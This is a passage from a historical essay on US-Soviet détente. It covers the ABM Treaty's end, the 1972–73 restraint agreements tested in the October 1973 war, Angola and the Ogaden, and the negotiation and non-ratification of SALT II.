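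On 9 May 1972, before the signing, the American delegation warned that if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977 with no replacement, but the United States stayed in the treaty. In late September both governments had announced separately that they would keep to the agreement's limits while they went on negotiating, and they did so. At a review of the ABM Treaty that autumn, they agreed that it was working well and needed no amendment.

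### The end of the ABM Treaty

President Reagan challenged the idea behind the treaty in March 1983, when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences. In 1985 his administration argued that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences if they used new technology such as lasers. This was hard to reconcile with the text, which bans developing and testing space-based defences and mentions no such exception. Reagan's administration never fully acted on its interpretation, and President Clinton's administration abandoned it in 1993.

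After the Soviet Union broke up, the parties had to decide which successor states the treaty bound. They also had to distinguish the defences it limited from those against shorter-range missiles, which it did not limit. The Federation of American Scientists lists the resulting agreements, which the governments signed in September 1997. The agreements never took effect because Clinton did not send them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to end the treaty.

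On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia and three other former Soviet republics the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush said that the treaty prevented his government from developing ways to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or hostile "rogue" states, an argument that was persuasive in Washington three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also argued that Russia was no longer an enemy, so the two countries did not need an agreement that rested on their ability to destroy each other.

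Opponents replied that terrorists were unlikely to use long-range missiles and that the United States could do much of its testing without breaking the treaty, or negotiate changes to it. They also feared that Russia and China would respond by building more offensive weapons. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

Both sides can cite events since then. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed a treaty to reduce their deployed strategic warheads, so the end of the ABM Treaty did not prevent further cuts. But on 14 June, the day after the United States left, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In March 2018 Putin presented a new heavy ICBM, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other weapons designed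 to get past American defences, and said that Russia had developed them in response to the withdrawal. Russia might have wanted some of these weapons anyway, and Putin had an interest in blaming Washington.

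## The promises of political restraint of 1972 and 1973

On 29 May 1972, three days after they signed SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a declaration on how their countries would behave towards each other. In June 1973 they added an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. In both documents they promised political restraint, so that quarrels elsewhere in the world would not lead to another confrontation like the one over Cuba. Neither document limited weapons. A war in the Middle East tested the promise fifteen weeks after the second signing.

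### What they promised

The 1972 declaration, the Basic Principles of Relations, has twelve points, which "The World and Japan" Database's *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972) reproduces in full. The second point, which caused most of the later arguments, committed both governments to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. It said that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with that aim. The governments also agreed to recognise each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality". In the third point they accepted a special responsibility to prevent conflicts that would raise international tensions.

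The declaration was not a treaty, and it contained no procedure for deciding whether either side had broken it. Its twelfth point left earlier obligations to other countries unchanged, so each side could keep supporting its allies.

The 1973 agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974), is legally binding. In Article II, each party agrees to refrain from threatening or using force against the other, its allies or any other country "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". Article IV requires the two powers to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if relations between them, or between either of them and another country, seem to carry a risk of nuclear conflict, or if a quarrel between other countries might draw the two powers into nuclear war. But Article VI exempts self-defence and commitments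 to allies, which governments usually cite to justify using force.

The agreement began as a Soviet proposal of May 1972 that the two powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Washington did not want this, because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Over the following year Kissinger, with help from British diplomats, turned the proposed ban into a promise to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war. An American official said in a briefing reproduced by CVCE (2003) that existing treaties and alliances would still apply if prevention failed.

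### Equality or good behaviour

The Soviet government valued the declaration mainly as recognition that the Soviet Union was now equal to the United States. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the United States accepted the Soviet draft without significant changes. Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute that studied the United States, wrote about the declaration in February 1973. In the extract published as *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, he contrasted the clause on unilateral advantage with the American belief in "military superiority" and negotiating from "positions of strength". On this reading, the clause restrained Washington at least as much as Moscow.

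Moscow did not think it had promised to stop supporting revolutions. The declaration's first point based relations on "peaceful coexistence", a Soviet term for avoiding war between states while the struggle between capitalism and socialism continued. Even so, the policy was awkward for Soviet ideologists. According to the diary of the party official Anatoly Chernyaev, published by the National Security Archive, the Politburo debated in the first half of 1973 how anyone could take the teaching on class struggle seriously if Brezhnev had chosen to coexist with the imperialists.

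In Washington, Nixon and Kissinger presented the declaration as a standard for Soviet conduct, above all in the Third World, the poorer countries where the two powers competed for influence. But they did not apply it very strictly to themselves. Three weeks before the signing, Nixon had ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Brezhnev still received him in Moscow while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam.

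The two sides also differed about the 1973 agreement. Fred Iklé, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent Kissinger recommendations on how to respond to Soviet activities concerning it. The recommendations, published by the Office of the Historian, included a warning that unilateral Soviet actions might lead to differences over the agreement's "meaning and purpose".

### Linkage

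Since the texts had no means of enforcement, Washington relied on linkage, under which progress on one issue depended on the rival's conduct on another. Nixon wanted this from the start of his presidency. Early in 1969 he told his senior officials that the two powers could not keep cooperating in one area while confronting each other in another. That April, according to Kleiman's *The Real Question…Europe's Security* (1973), Kissinger told a visitor that the President believed a "profound transformation" of relations was possible. Meanwhile the administration was delaying SALT, which Moscow wanted to begin.

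Kissinger described linkage as a balance between "the carrot and the stick" in memoir extracts that Time published as *The Detente Dilemma*. He credited quiet diplomacy with raising Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union from 400 people in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973. Senator Henry Jackson demanded that trade benefits depend on emigration reaching 100,000 people a year. Congress passed a law linking the two at the end of 1974, and in January 1975 Moscow rejected the trade agreement it had signed with Nixon.

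Kissinger blamed Watergate, the scandal that forced Nixon from office, and his opponents in Congress for removing the incentives he could offer Moscow without giving him stronger means of pressure. He had an obvious interest in blaming others, but his complaint has some merit. A president cannot offer trade in return for restraint if Congress has already made that trade conditional on something else. Linkage also assumed that Moscow wanted American favours more than influence abroad, which was never clear.

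### The October 1973 war

On the night of 23 June 1973, the day after signing the agreement, Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up at Nixon's house in California to warn them about the Middle East. He feared a new war unless the two powers pushed Israel and the Arab states towards a settlement. According to Burr's *The October War and U.S. Policy* (2003), Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that night. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October.

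The October 1973 war was a poor start for the promise to prevent dangerous conflicts. William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East for the National Security Council at the time, thinks a major American diplomatic effort in mid-1973 could have prevented it. Quandt (2023) points out in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that most Egyptian accounts place President Anwar Sadat's final decision to go to war after the June summit, which suggested that Washington planned no such effort. Burr is more doubtful, since Sadat had already made a basic decision for war in October 1972. Moscow was also at fault because it learned of the plan in October 1973, shortly before the attack, and did not tell Washington.

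Both powers then flew weapons to their allies. Washington at first tried to keep its help inconspicuous because Kissinger wanted to deal with the Arab governments afterwards. On 13 October he told colleagues that the aim was to "get the war over in a way the Arabs have to come to us", according to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a Pentagon history. This strategy sought a "unilateral advantage" over the Soviet Union.

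The two governments also cooperated to some extent. On 12 and 13 October both supported a ceasefire in place, which Israel accepted but Sadat refused. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later called this the best moment to end the war and preserve détente. A week later Egypt was losing, and Brezhnev invited Kissinger to Moscow. Nixon instructed Kissinger to seek a general settlement that the two powers would impose together. Kissinger ignored the instruction because he wanted to keep Moscow out of the peace process, but he and Brezhnev quickly agreed on a ceasefire. The UN Security Council adopted it, and it took effect on the evening of 22 October.

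By then Kissinger had told the Israelis that they need not observe the ceasefire too strictly. He cabled from Moscow that he could accept their taking "slightly longer" than the deadline. In Tel Aviv on 22 October he told Prime Minister Golda Meir that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her forces moved while he was flying home. That night Israeli forces began to encircle Egypt's Third Army. Kissinger later wrote that he had "a sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened them. Jackson and Trachtenberg (2021) conclude in *A Self-Inflicted Wound* that he "essentially reneged" on his agreement with the Soviet leaders.

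Brezhnev protested, partly over the hotline, and suspected a secret deal. On 24 October he proposed that the two powers send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". American officials ordered a military alert before replying in writing.

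| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October, about 10 p.m. | Dobrynin dictates Brezhnev's message to Kissinger by telephone |
| 10:20 p.m. | Kissinger and Alexander Haig, by then Nixon's chief of staff, discuss the message |
| 11:41 p.m. | Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, orders DEFCON 3 |
| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | The American reply reaches the Soviet embassy |
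| 3:40 p.m. | Brezhnev's answer reaches Washington |

DEFCON, short for defense condition, is a scale of American military readiness that runs from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. The Air Force Historical Foundation lists this alert as the first worldwide DEFCON 3 since the Cuban missile crisis. Officials also alerted an airborne division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

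Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Kissinger and Haig to plan a firm reaction, and that the situation called for "even the shock of a military alert". According to Burr, however, Nixon was overwhelmed by Watergate, did not see Brezhnev's message until the next day and took no part in the discussions. The reply went out in his name without his seeing it. Quandt also writes that the officials ordered the alert without Nixon's direct participation. Kissinger thought Moscow was exploiting Nixon's weakness, and told Haig that the Soviets saw "a cripple facing impeachment".

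The officials had some reason for alarm. Earlier in the war they had learned that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and now Soviet transport planes had stopped flying supplies to Egypt, which might have meant Moscow needed the planes to carry troops. But Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo discussions during the war, later said that none of the leaders intended to intervene or expected an American alert. Brezhnev had added the sentence about unilateral steps himself, to put pressure on Washington. Moscow was also getting late information from the front, so it believed heavy fighting was continuing when Washington thought the front was quiet. History News Network's *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, which describes translated Soviet documents, attributes Soviet behaviour to bad crisis management.

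Each government had grounds to accuse the other of breaking the new promises. In their reply to Brezhnev, the Americans argued that unilateral action would violate the Basic Principles and Article II. They left out the clause on unilateral advantage, and Burr observes that neither government was keeping to it. Dobrynin, who heard about the alert on the radio, suggested in his *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973) that Moscow demand an explanation under Article IV and announce publicly that it had done so. Brezhnev's answer mentioned neither the article nor the alert. He wrote that he had sent 70 observers to Egypt and was ready to work with American ones. Dobrynin recorded Kissinger's "clear satisfaction" in his *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973).

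The strongest charge is against Kissinger, who had just negotiated the ceasefire and then encouraged an ally to ignore its deadline. Brezhnev's threat was also hard to reconcile with Article II, though he made it only after proposing joint action, and he was trying to enforce a Security Council resolution. On Article IV, the two sides had been consulting all week, but when the danger became acute, the Americans put their forces on alert and took about six more hours to deliver a reply. Nixon defended this on 27 October in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* by quoting back to Brezhnev his own sentence about unilateral steps.

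Kissinger finally made Israel let food and medicine through to the Third Army, and the ceasefire held. On the afternoon before the crisis broke, he had told his staff that the war could easily have escalated without the close relationship with Moscow. Burr agrees that détente helped prevent a serious clash. But Egypt soon moved from the Soviet side to the American one, which was the largest gain either power made in the region during the decade. American critics of détente nevertheless remembered the episode mainly for Brezhnev's threat.

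### Angola, 1975–1976

Portugal agreed in January 1975 to leave Angola that November, and three movements fought for power. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the MPLA. The United States backed the FNLA and later UNITA as well, while China, Zaire and South Africa each helped one or both of them.

It is hard to say who intervened first. Moscow had supported the MPLA on and off for years and stepped up its arms shipments around the beginning of 1975. In January the American committee that oversaw covert operations approved $300,000 for the FNLA. In July President Gerald Ford approved a much larger secret programme of arms and money, which eventually cost about $32 million. South African troops invaded in October and advanced quickly towards the capital, Luanda. In November Cuba began sending combat troops to stop them. It had about 36,000 soldiers in the country by the spring, and the MPLA won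 the war.

Kissinger argued that Soviet and Cuban conduct in Angola violated the Basic Principles. The scale of the intervention supports him, because neither superpower had ever helped put so large a foreign army into an African civil war. But his own government was secretly arming the other side, and American officials were in contact with the South Africans. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who worked in Cuban archives, concluded that Castro sent the troops without asking Moscow first. The Soviet Union supplied their weapons and later flew many of the soldiers to Angola, so it shared responsibility, but it had not planned the operation as a test of détente.

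Neither government consulted the other when consultation might have helped. Washington did not raise Angola seriously with Moscow until the autumn of 1975, when its allies were already fighting. Article IV did not require it to do so earlier, since nobody saw a risk of nuclear war. By Kissinger's account, Soviet supply flights stopped on 9 December, after Ford complained to Dobrynin, and resumed about two weeks later. During the pause, the Senate voted to cut off money for the American operation. Kissinger took this as proof that firmness would have worked. The dates fit his interpretation, but a two-week pause during a war may have had other causes.

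In February 1976 Brezhnev told a party congress that détente did not abolish the laws of the class struggle. He was saying openly what the Soviet reading of "peaceful coexistence" had implied in 1972.

### The Ogaden, 1977–1978

The next test came in the Horn of Africa, where the two powers exchanged allies. Ethiopia had been an American client until officers overthrew its emperor in 1974. Neighbouring Somalia was a Soviet ally and gave the Soviet Navy a base at Berbera. Early in 1977 President Carter's administration cut military aid to Ethiopia because of its human rights record, and Ethiopia turned to Moscow for weapons. Somalia claimed the Ogaden, a mostly Somali region of Ethiopia, and invaded it in July.

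Moscow had tried to keep both Somalia and Ethiopia as allies and now had to choose. It stopped arming Somalia, which expelled Soviet advisers in November 1977. Moscow then sent Ethiopia about $1 billion in weapons by air and sea, and more than 10,000 Cuban troops went to fight there. Soviet generals helped direct the campaign, and Somalia withdrew in March 1978.

Washington was more cautious than in Angola, but it was not blameless. In July 1977 the Carter administration offered in principle to supply Somalia with defensive arms, just as Somalia began its invasion of Ethiopia. It withdrew the offer once the facts were clear. It also rejected a Soviet suggestion of joint mediation because it did not want to legitimise a Soviet role in the region. Kissinger had reasoned similarly about the Middle East, and the refusal is hard to reconcile with the promise to prevent conflicts together.

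The case that Moscow broke a promise is weaker in Ethiopia than in Angola. Somalia was the aggressor, and Moscow was helping a recognised government defend its borders at that government's request. American officials feared that the Ethiopians and Cubans would advance into Somalia. Moscow assured them that they would not, and they did not. The Soviet Union gained a much larger ally by intervening but lost the base at Berbera, which American forces obtained the right to use in 1980.

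### Brzezinski and Vance

The war in the Ogaden divided Carter's two main foreign policy advisers. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought that Moscow was using the Cubans to see how much it could get away with, and he wanted to send an aircraft carrier there. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, thought that the war had local causes and that Washington should work through African governments and press for a ceasefire. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, joined Vance in opposing the carrier, because nobody could say what it would do if the Cubans kept advancing.

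Vance and Brzezinski also disagreed about linkage. Carter had come into office intending to negotiate on arms whatever Moscow did elsewhere. In early March 1978 Brzezinski told reporters that the United States was not imposing linkage but that Soviet behaviour might do so, and Carter made much the same point the next day. Vance publicly denied that there was any linkage, and in a private meeting he objected that talk of it could lose them the SALT treaty.

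Vance argued that limits on Soviet missiles were in the American interest, so refusing them would punish the United States as well. This was sound, but it did not answer Brzezinski's political point that senators and voters would not trust an arms treaty with a government that seemed to be advancing everywhere else. Brzezinski later wrote that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden. He was right that the conflicts would make ratification harder, but he had contributed to the problem. As the President's own adviser, he had announced that the conflicts and arms control were connected, which made it harder for others to keep them separate.

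### Vague words or conflicting interests?

The texts are easy to fault because neither government ever defined "unilateral advantage". Almost any success in foreign policy puts someone else at a disadvantage, and a rule against all such successes would have forbidden both Kissinger's diplomacy in Egypt and the Soviet airlift to Ethiopia. The agreement on incidents at sea, signed four days before the Basic Principles, was clearer. It listed forbidden acts and provided for yearly meetings, whereas the two governments held no annual review of Angola.

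The ceasefire of October 1973 was the clearest commitment in these three conflicts, and the one Kissinger undermined most directly. It had a deadline, and everyone understood what it meant to stop fighting. Kissinger loosened it because Israel was winning and he wanted to reduce Moscow's influence in the region, so better wording would not have stopped him.

The unwritten understanding over Cuba supports the same conclusion. It was even vaguer than the Basic Principles, but both governments wanted to avoid another missile crisis, so in 1970 they quickly agreed on what it meant for submarines. They never tried to agree on what "unilateral advantage" meant. They could easily have written a specific rule, such as a ban on sending combat troops into other countries' wars. If it had also covered transport, it would have ruled out the Soviet flights that carried Cuban troops to Angola. But in May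 1972 the United States still had troops in South Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not intend to abandon movements it regarded as allies.

The two powers' conflicting interests therefore explain more of the damage than the vague wording does, and they are also much of the reason the wording was vague. American Foreign Relations similarly calls the declaration an attempt to paper over the rivalry. The wording still did some damage, because the promise was so broad that each government could sincerely believe it had kept its word and the other had cheated. Americans who had expected Soviet restraint in Africa felt deceived, while Soviet leaders thought Washington was denying them the equality it had accepted in writing. Without the declaration, the two powers would probably have acted much the same way in Angola, but there would have been less talk of betrayal.

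In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union repeated the disputed phrase in their principles for the next round of arms talks, also printed in the United Nations Treaty Series. The phrase was easier to apply there because negotiators could at least count launchers.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War has no end date or withdrawal clause, and neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have renounced it, so it is presumably still in force between the United States and Russia in 2026. The duty to consult in Article IV would be its most useful part in a new crisis, but the article does not create a channel or name anyone to do the consulting.

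## SALT II and the end of détente

The talks on a second missile agreement, SALT II, began in November 1972 and took more than six years. They were meant to replace the 1972 freeze on launchers with a long-term treaty, and Washington wanted equal limits for both sides, as Senator Jackson had demanded. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. By then it lacked the votes to pass the Senate, and after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it.

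### Vladivostok and the offer of March 1977

President Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on an outline for SALT II. Each side could have up to 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Brezhnev also dropped his demand that the total include American aircraft that could reach Soviet territory from Europe or from carriers.

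Disputes about two new weapons kept the outline from becoming a treaty. The United States was developing long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, and the Soviet Union was building a bomber the Americans called the Backfire. More than two years later, Gromyko and Vance still disagreed about what their leaders had agreed, according to the Soviet transcript *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). Gromyko said that a memorandum of December 1974 covered cruise missiles. Vance replied that it mentioned only "air-to-ground" missiles, which he took to mean ballistic ones. The Americans also feared that the Backfire could reach the United States by refuelling in the air. Gromyko answered that by that reasoning American Phantom fighters were strategic bombers too.

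Ford had little room to compromise in 1976 because Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination and attacking détente. Ford stopped using the word "détente" in March of that year.

Carter thought the Vladivostok ceilings were too high. He spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's packages, according to the Office of the Historian. Jackson sent him a memorandum on SALT in February 1977, which appears in the National Security Archive's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, a collection of documents. In late March Vance took a far-reaching proposal to Moscow:

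- 1,800 to 2,000 launchers and bombers on each side;
- 1,100 to 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, no more than 550 of them for ICBMs;
- 150 modern heavy ICBMs, a type that only the Soviet Union had;
- no new or mobile ICBMs, no improvements to existing ones and only six ICBM test flights a year.

He also brought a simpler offer to sign a treaty with the Vladivostok limits and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber for later. The Soviet government rejected both offers.

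Under the larger proposal, Moscow would have given up weapons it already had in return for weapons the United States had not yet built. The limit on MIRVed ICBMs was 550, the number the United States already had, so it would not have had to give up any. It would have cancelled the M-X, a planned heavy missile, while the Soviet Union halved its planned force of about 300 heavy missiles. Vance said that the United States had 2,150 launchers and bombers, so a ceiling of 2,000 would have required it to cut 150. The Soviet Union, with about 2,500, would have had to cut about 500.

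A week before the talks, Ambassador Dobrynin asked Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, what the Soviet Union would get in exchange and warned him that neither version could lead to agreement (Dobrynin, 1977, *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*). In Moscow, Gromyko asked whether the next American government would just as easily throw everything they had agreed "into the bin".

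The proposal would have reduced the threat to American missile silos more than anything the two sides later signed, but it was poor diplomacy. Brezhnev had negotiated the Vladivostok outline himself, and Carter was asking him to abandon it within weeks. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II the Path to Frustration* (1996) argues that the nuclear relationship resisted sudden change, so arms control in the 1970s usually required long negotiation.

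According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed on a three-part compromise later in 1977. A treaty lasting through 1985 would build on the Vladivostok numbers, a protocol lasting about three years would deal with some of the hardest questions, and a joint statement would set goals for SALT III.

### What the treaty limited

Negotiators nearly finished SALT II in December 1978. Two members of the American delegation had already flown home for Christmas, and the White House had alerted the television networks, according to Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected*. The talks stalled just after Carter announced that he would open full diplomatic relations with China, and the treaty took another six months. Carter denied that the China decision would affect SALT. Some technical questions were still open, so China was probably not the only reason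 for the delay.

Carter and Brezhnev signed the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The table compares its main limits with the forces each side declared that day.

| | Limit for each side | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
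| MIRVed missile launchers, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed ICBM launchers | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers to reach the limit of 2,250, and the United States 33. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* had reported that the Pentagon could add weapons, since it deployed only about 2,150. The U.S. figures probably differ because of old bombers in storage, which the treaty counted.

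Several clauses of SALT II closed gaps in the 1972 agreement. The earlier rule had let a silo's volume grow by about half. SALT II capped the increase at 32%, the result of widening a silo by 15% without deepening it (1.15² ≈ 1.32). It also included a definition of a heavy missile, which the Americans had failed to get in 1972. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, so nobody needed to look inside individual missiles.

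The limits still allowed many more warheads. If the Soviet Union had built all 820 permitted MIRVed ICBMs, with ten warheads on each of 300 heavy missiles and six on each of the other 520, it would have had 6,120 warheads (300 × 10 + 520 × 6), about twice as many as it had in 1978–79. Under Carter's March 1977 proposal, with 150 heavy missiles and 400 lighter ones, the total would have been 3,900.

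Supporters pointed out that the treaty limited each existing type of ICBM to the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests. The Soviet heavy missile was large enough to carry twenty or more. At twenty each, 300 of these missiles alone would have carried 6,000 warheads.

SALT II did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber toward its limits. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not extend the bomber's range enough to reach the United States or increase its production, and he confirmed that it would build no more than 30 a year. The treaty's protocol banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, but only until the end of 1981.

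Verification depended on national technical means, including listening to telemetry, the data that missiles radio to the ground during tests. In July 1978 the Soviet Union had encrypted the data from a test over the Pacific. The treaty allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, a condition open to dispute. The United States had also just lost its listening posts in Iran to the revolution, so senators had practical reasons to ask whether it could detect cheating.

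### The campaign against détente

Jackson had also been attacking détente through trade legislation since 1972. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which had led Moscow to reject its trade agreement with Washington, denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975, then rose to a record of about 51,000 in 1979, although the Soviet Union still had no trade benefits. Moscow was hoping for a SALT treaty at the time, so it may have cared more about its overall relations with Washington than about the law.

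Another challenge came in 1976, when the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts review the secret intelligence behind the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, Team B. In its report that December, Team B argued that CIA analysts had counted weapons and neglected intentions, and that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

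Team B's criticism of method had some merit, because American officials had badly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s. But Team B tended to interpret missing evidence in the most alarming way. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was less than half that. At the production rate Brezhnev confirmed in Vienna, building 500 would have taken more than sixteen years.

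Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, belonged to Team B and helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger. The committee, a group of former officials, academics and union leaders, announced itself in November 1976, days after Carter's election, and campaigned for higher military spending and against SALT II. Many members were Democrats, so Carter could not dismiss them as partisan opponents.

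The opposition was strong from early on. In March 1977 the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke, Carter's choice as chief SALT negotiator, by 58 votes to 40. The 40 votes against him were six more than the 34 needed to block a treaty.

### The SS-20 and NATO's new missiles

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any target in Western Europe. It replaced older missiles, including the SS-4, the type that Khrushchev had sent to Cuba. Its range of about 5,000 kilometres was too short for it to count as an intercontinental missile under SALT II, which set the threshold at 5,500.

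Both superpowers were content to leave the SS-20 out of the SALT II talks. In March 1977 Gromyko said he would "object categorically" to discussing it, because it was not a strategic weapon. Vance was mainly concerned that the Soviet Union might turn the missile into an ICBM by adding a third stage. When Gromyko brought up American forces based near Soviet territory, Vance warned that Washington would then have to raise Soviet medium-range missiles, so each side could keep its own weapons out of the talks by not bringing up the other's.

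SALT II's focus on long-range forces suited Washington and Moscow better than it suited Western Europe. In October 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in London that if the superpowers balanced their long-range forces, Soviet advantages in Europe would matter more. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe, 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. The American missiles were not due until 1983, by which time the SALT II protocol would have expired.

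The Soviet government saw the decision as a way around SALT II, since the Pershings could hit Soviet territory within minutes. NATO governments saw it as a response to missiles Moscow was already deploying. Both sides had grounds for complaint because the treaty covered neither kind of weapon. The dispute outlasted détente by several years. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived, but in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left that treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on such weapons.

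### The Senate and Afghanistan

The dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's work on SALT II in September 1979. In November, the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6, a 60% majority, but it would need two-thirds in the full Senate. In December, 19 senators wrote to Carter about their doubts. Carter (1979), in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, thanked them for welcoming his administration's statements on military spending and noted their worries about the balance between the two powers. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, supported the treaty despite receiving many letters and petitions against it from West Virginia, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

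Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the talks and then opposed the treaty, estimated that about 55 senators supported it. It needed 67 votes if every senator took part. In the oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, he recalled that the treaty had been "dead in the water for several months" before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He was not a neutral observer, and some supporters still hoped to win over undecided senators by spending more on defence, but his count is plausible.

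Soviet leaders also seem to have thought they had little left to lose. In March 1979, after a revolt in the city of Herat, Afghanistan's communist government asked for Soviet troops, but the Politburo refused. According to the minutes, which became available after the Cold War, Gromyko warned that intervention would throw away years of work on détente and arms control. On 12 December, the day of NATO's decision, a small group around Brezhnev approved an invasion. They feared the new Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, would lose the war against the rebels or turn to Washington. By then SALT II was in trouble and NATO was going ahead with its missiles, so Gromyko's argument had lost much of its force.

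Carter had hoped for a Senate vote on SALT II in early spring, but on 3 January 1980 he asked Byrd to delay the debate. The White House (1980) said that he still believed ratification was in the national interest but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time". Carter also stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and organised a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The specialists Southerland (1980) interviewed for *Delay on SALT* doubted that the Senate could approve the treaty that year, if ever, and the Senate never voted on it.

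### Observed without ratification

The treaty nevertheless restrained both sides for six years. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint. When a new missile submarine later entered service, the United States dismantled an older one to stay within the limits.

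Neither country fully observed the treaty. The Soviet Union never reduced its forces to 2,250, which the treaty would have required only if it took effect. In 1984 and 1985 Reagan accused it of violations, including heavily encrypting telemetry and testing a second new type of ICBM when the treaty allowed one. Moscow said the missile was an improved version of an old one. Reagan still kept to the limits until May 1986, when he said future American decisions would depend on the Soviet threat and not on SALT. That November the United States exceeded the limit of 1,320 by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

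The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if ratified, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The two governments therefore kept most of its limits for longer than ratification would have required, probably because the limits fitted their plans and each could check the other's compliance by satellite.

### Why détente collapsed

Many Americans blamed Soviet expansion for the end of détente, and Afghanistan was their best evidence. In *The Global Cold War* (2005), which draws on archives from several countries, the historian Odd Arne Westad emphasizes the wider conflict in the Third World. He describes how success in Angola encouraged Soviet officials to think they could help revolutions elsewhere. But he argues that ideology drove both superpowers to intervene, so his work does not support blaming Soviet aggression alone. The Politburo's refusal to send troops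 to Afghanistan in March 1979 is also hard to reconcile with a plan to expand.

The order of events supports an explanation based on American politics. Jackson–Vanik became law ten months before Cuban combat troops began arriving in Angola, and 40 senators voted against Warnke before the war in the Ogaden, so the opposition was not just a reaction to those wars. But opponents still needed Soviet conduct to persuade undecided senators, and American politics cannot explain why Moscow deployed the SS-20 or invaded Afghanistan.

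New weapons harmed SALT II mainly by delaying it. Cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber held up the treaty after 1974, and Carter's proposal of March 1977 added to the delay, but negotiators eventually found a formula for both weapons. MIRVs had been a larger problem in 1972 and had not prevented détente. If Ford had been able to sign a treaty in 1975 or 1976, the Senate would have considered it before the Ogaden war, the Iranian revolution and the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba.

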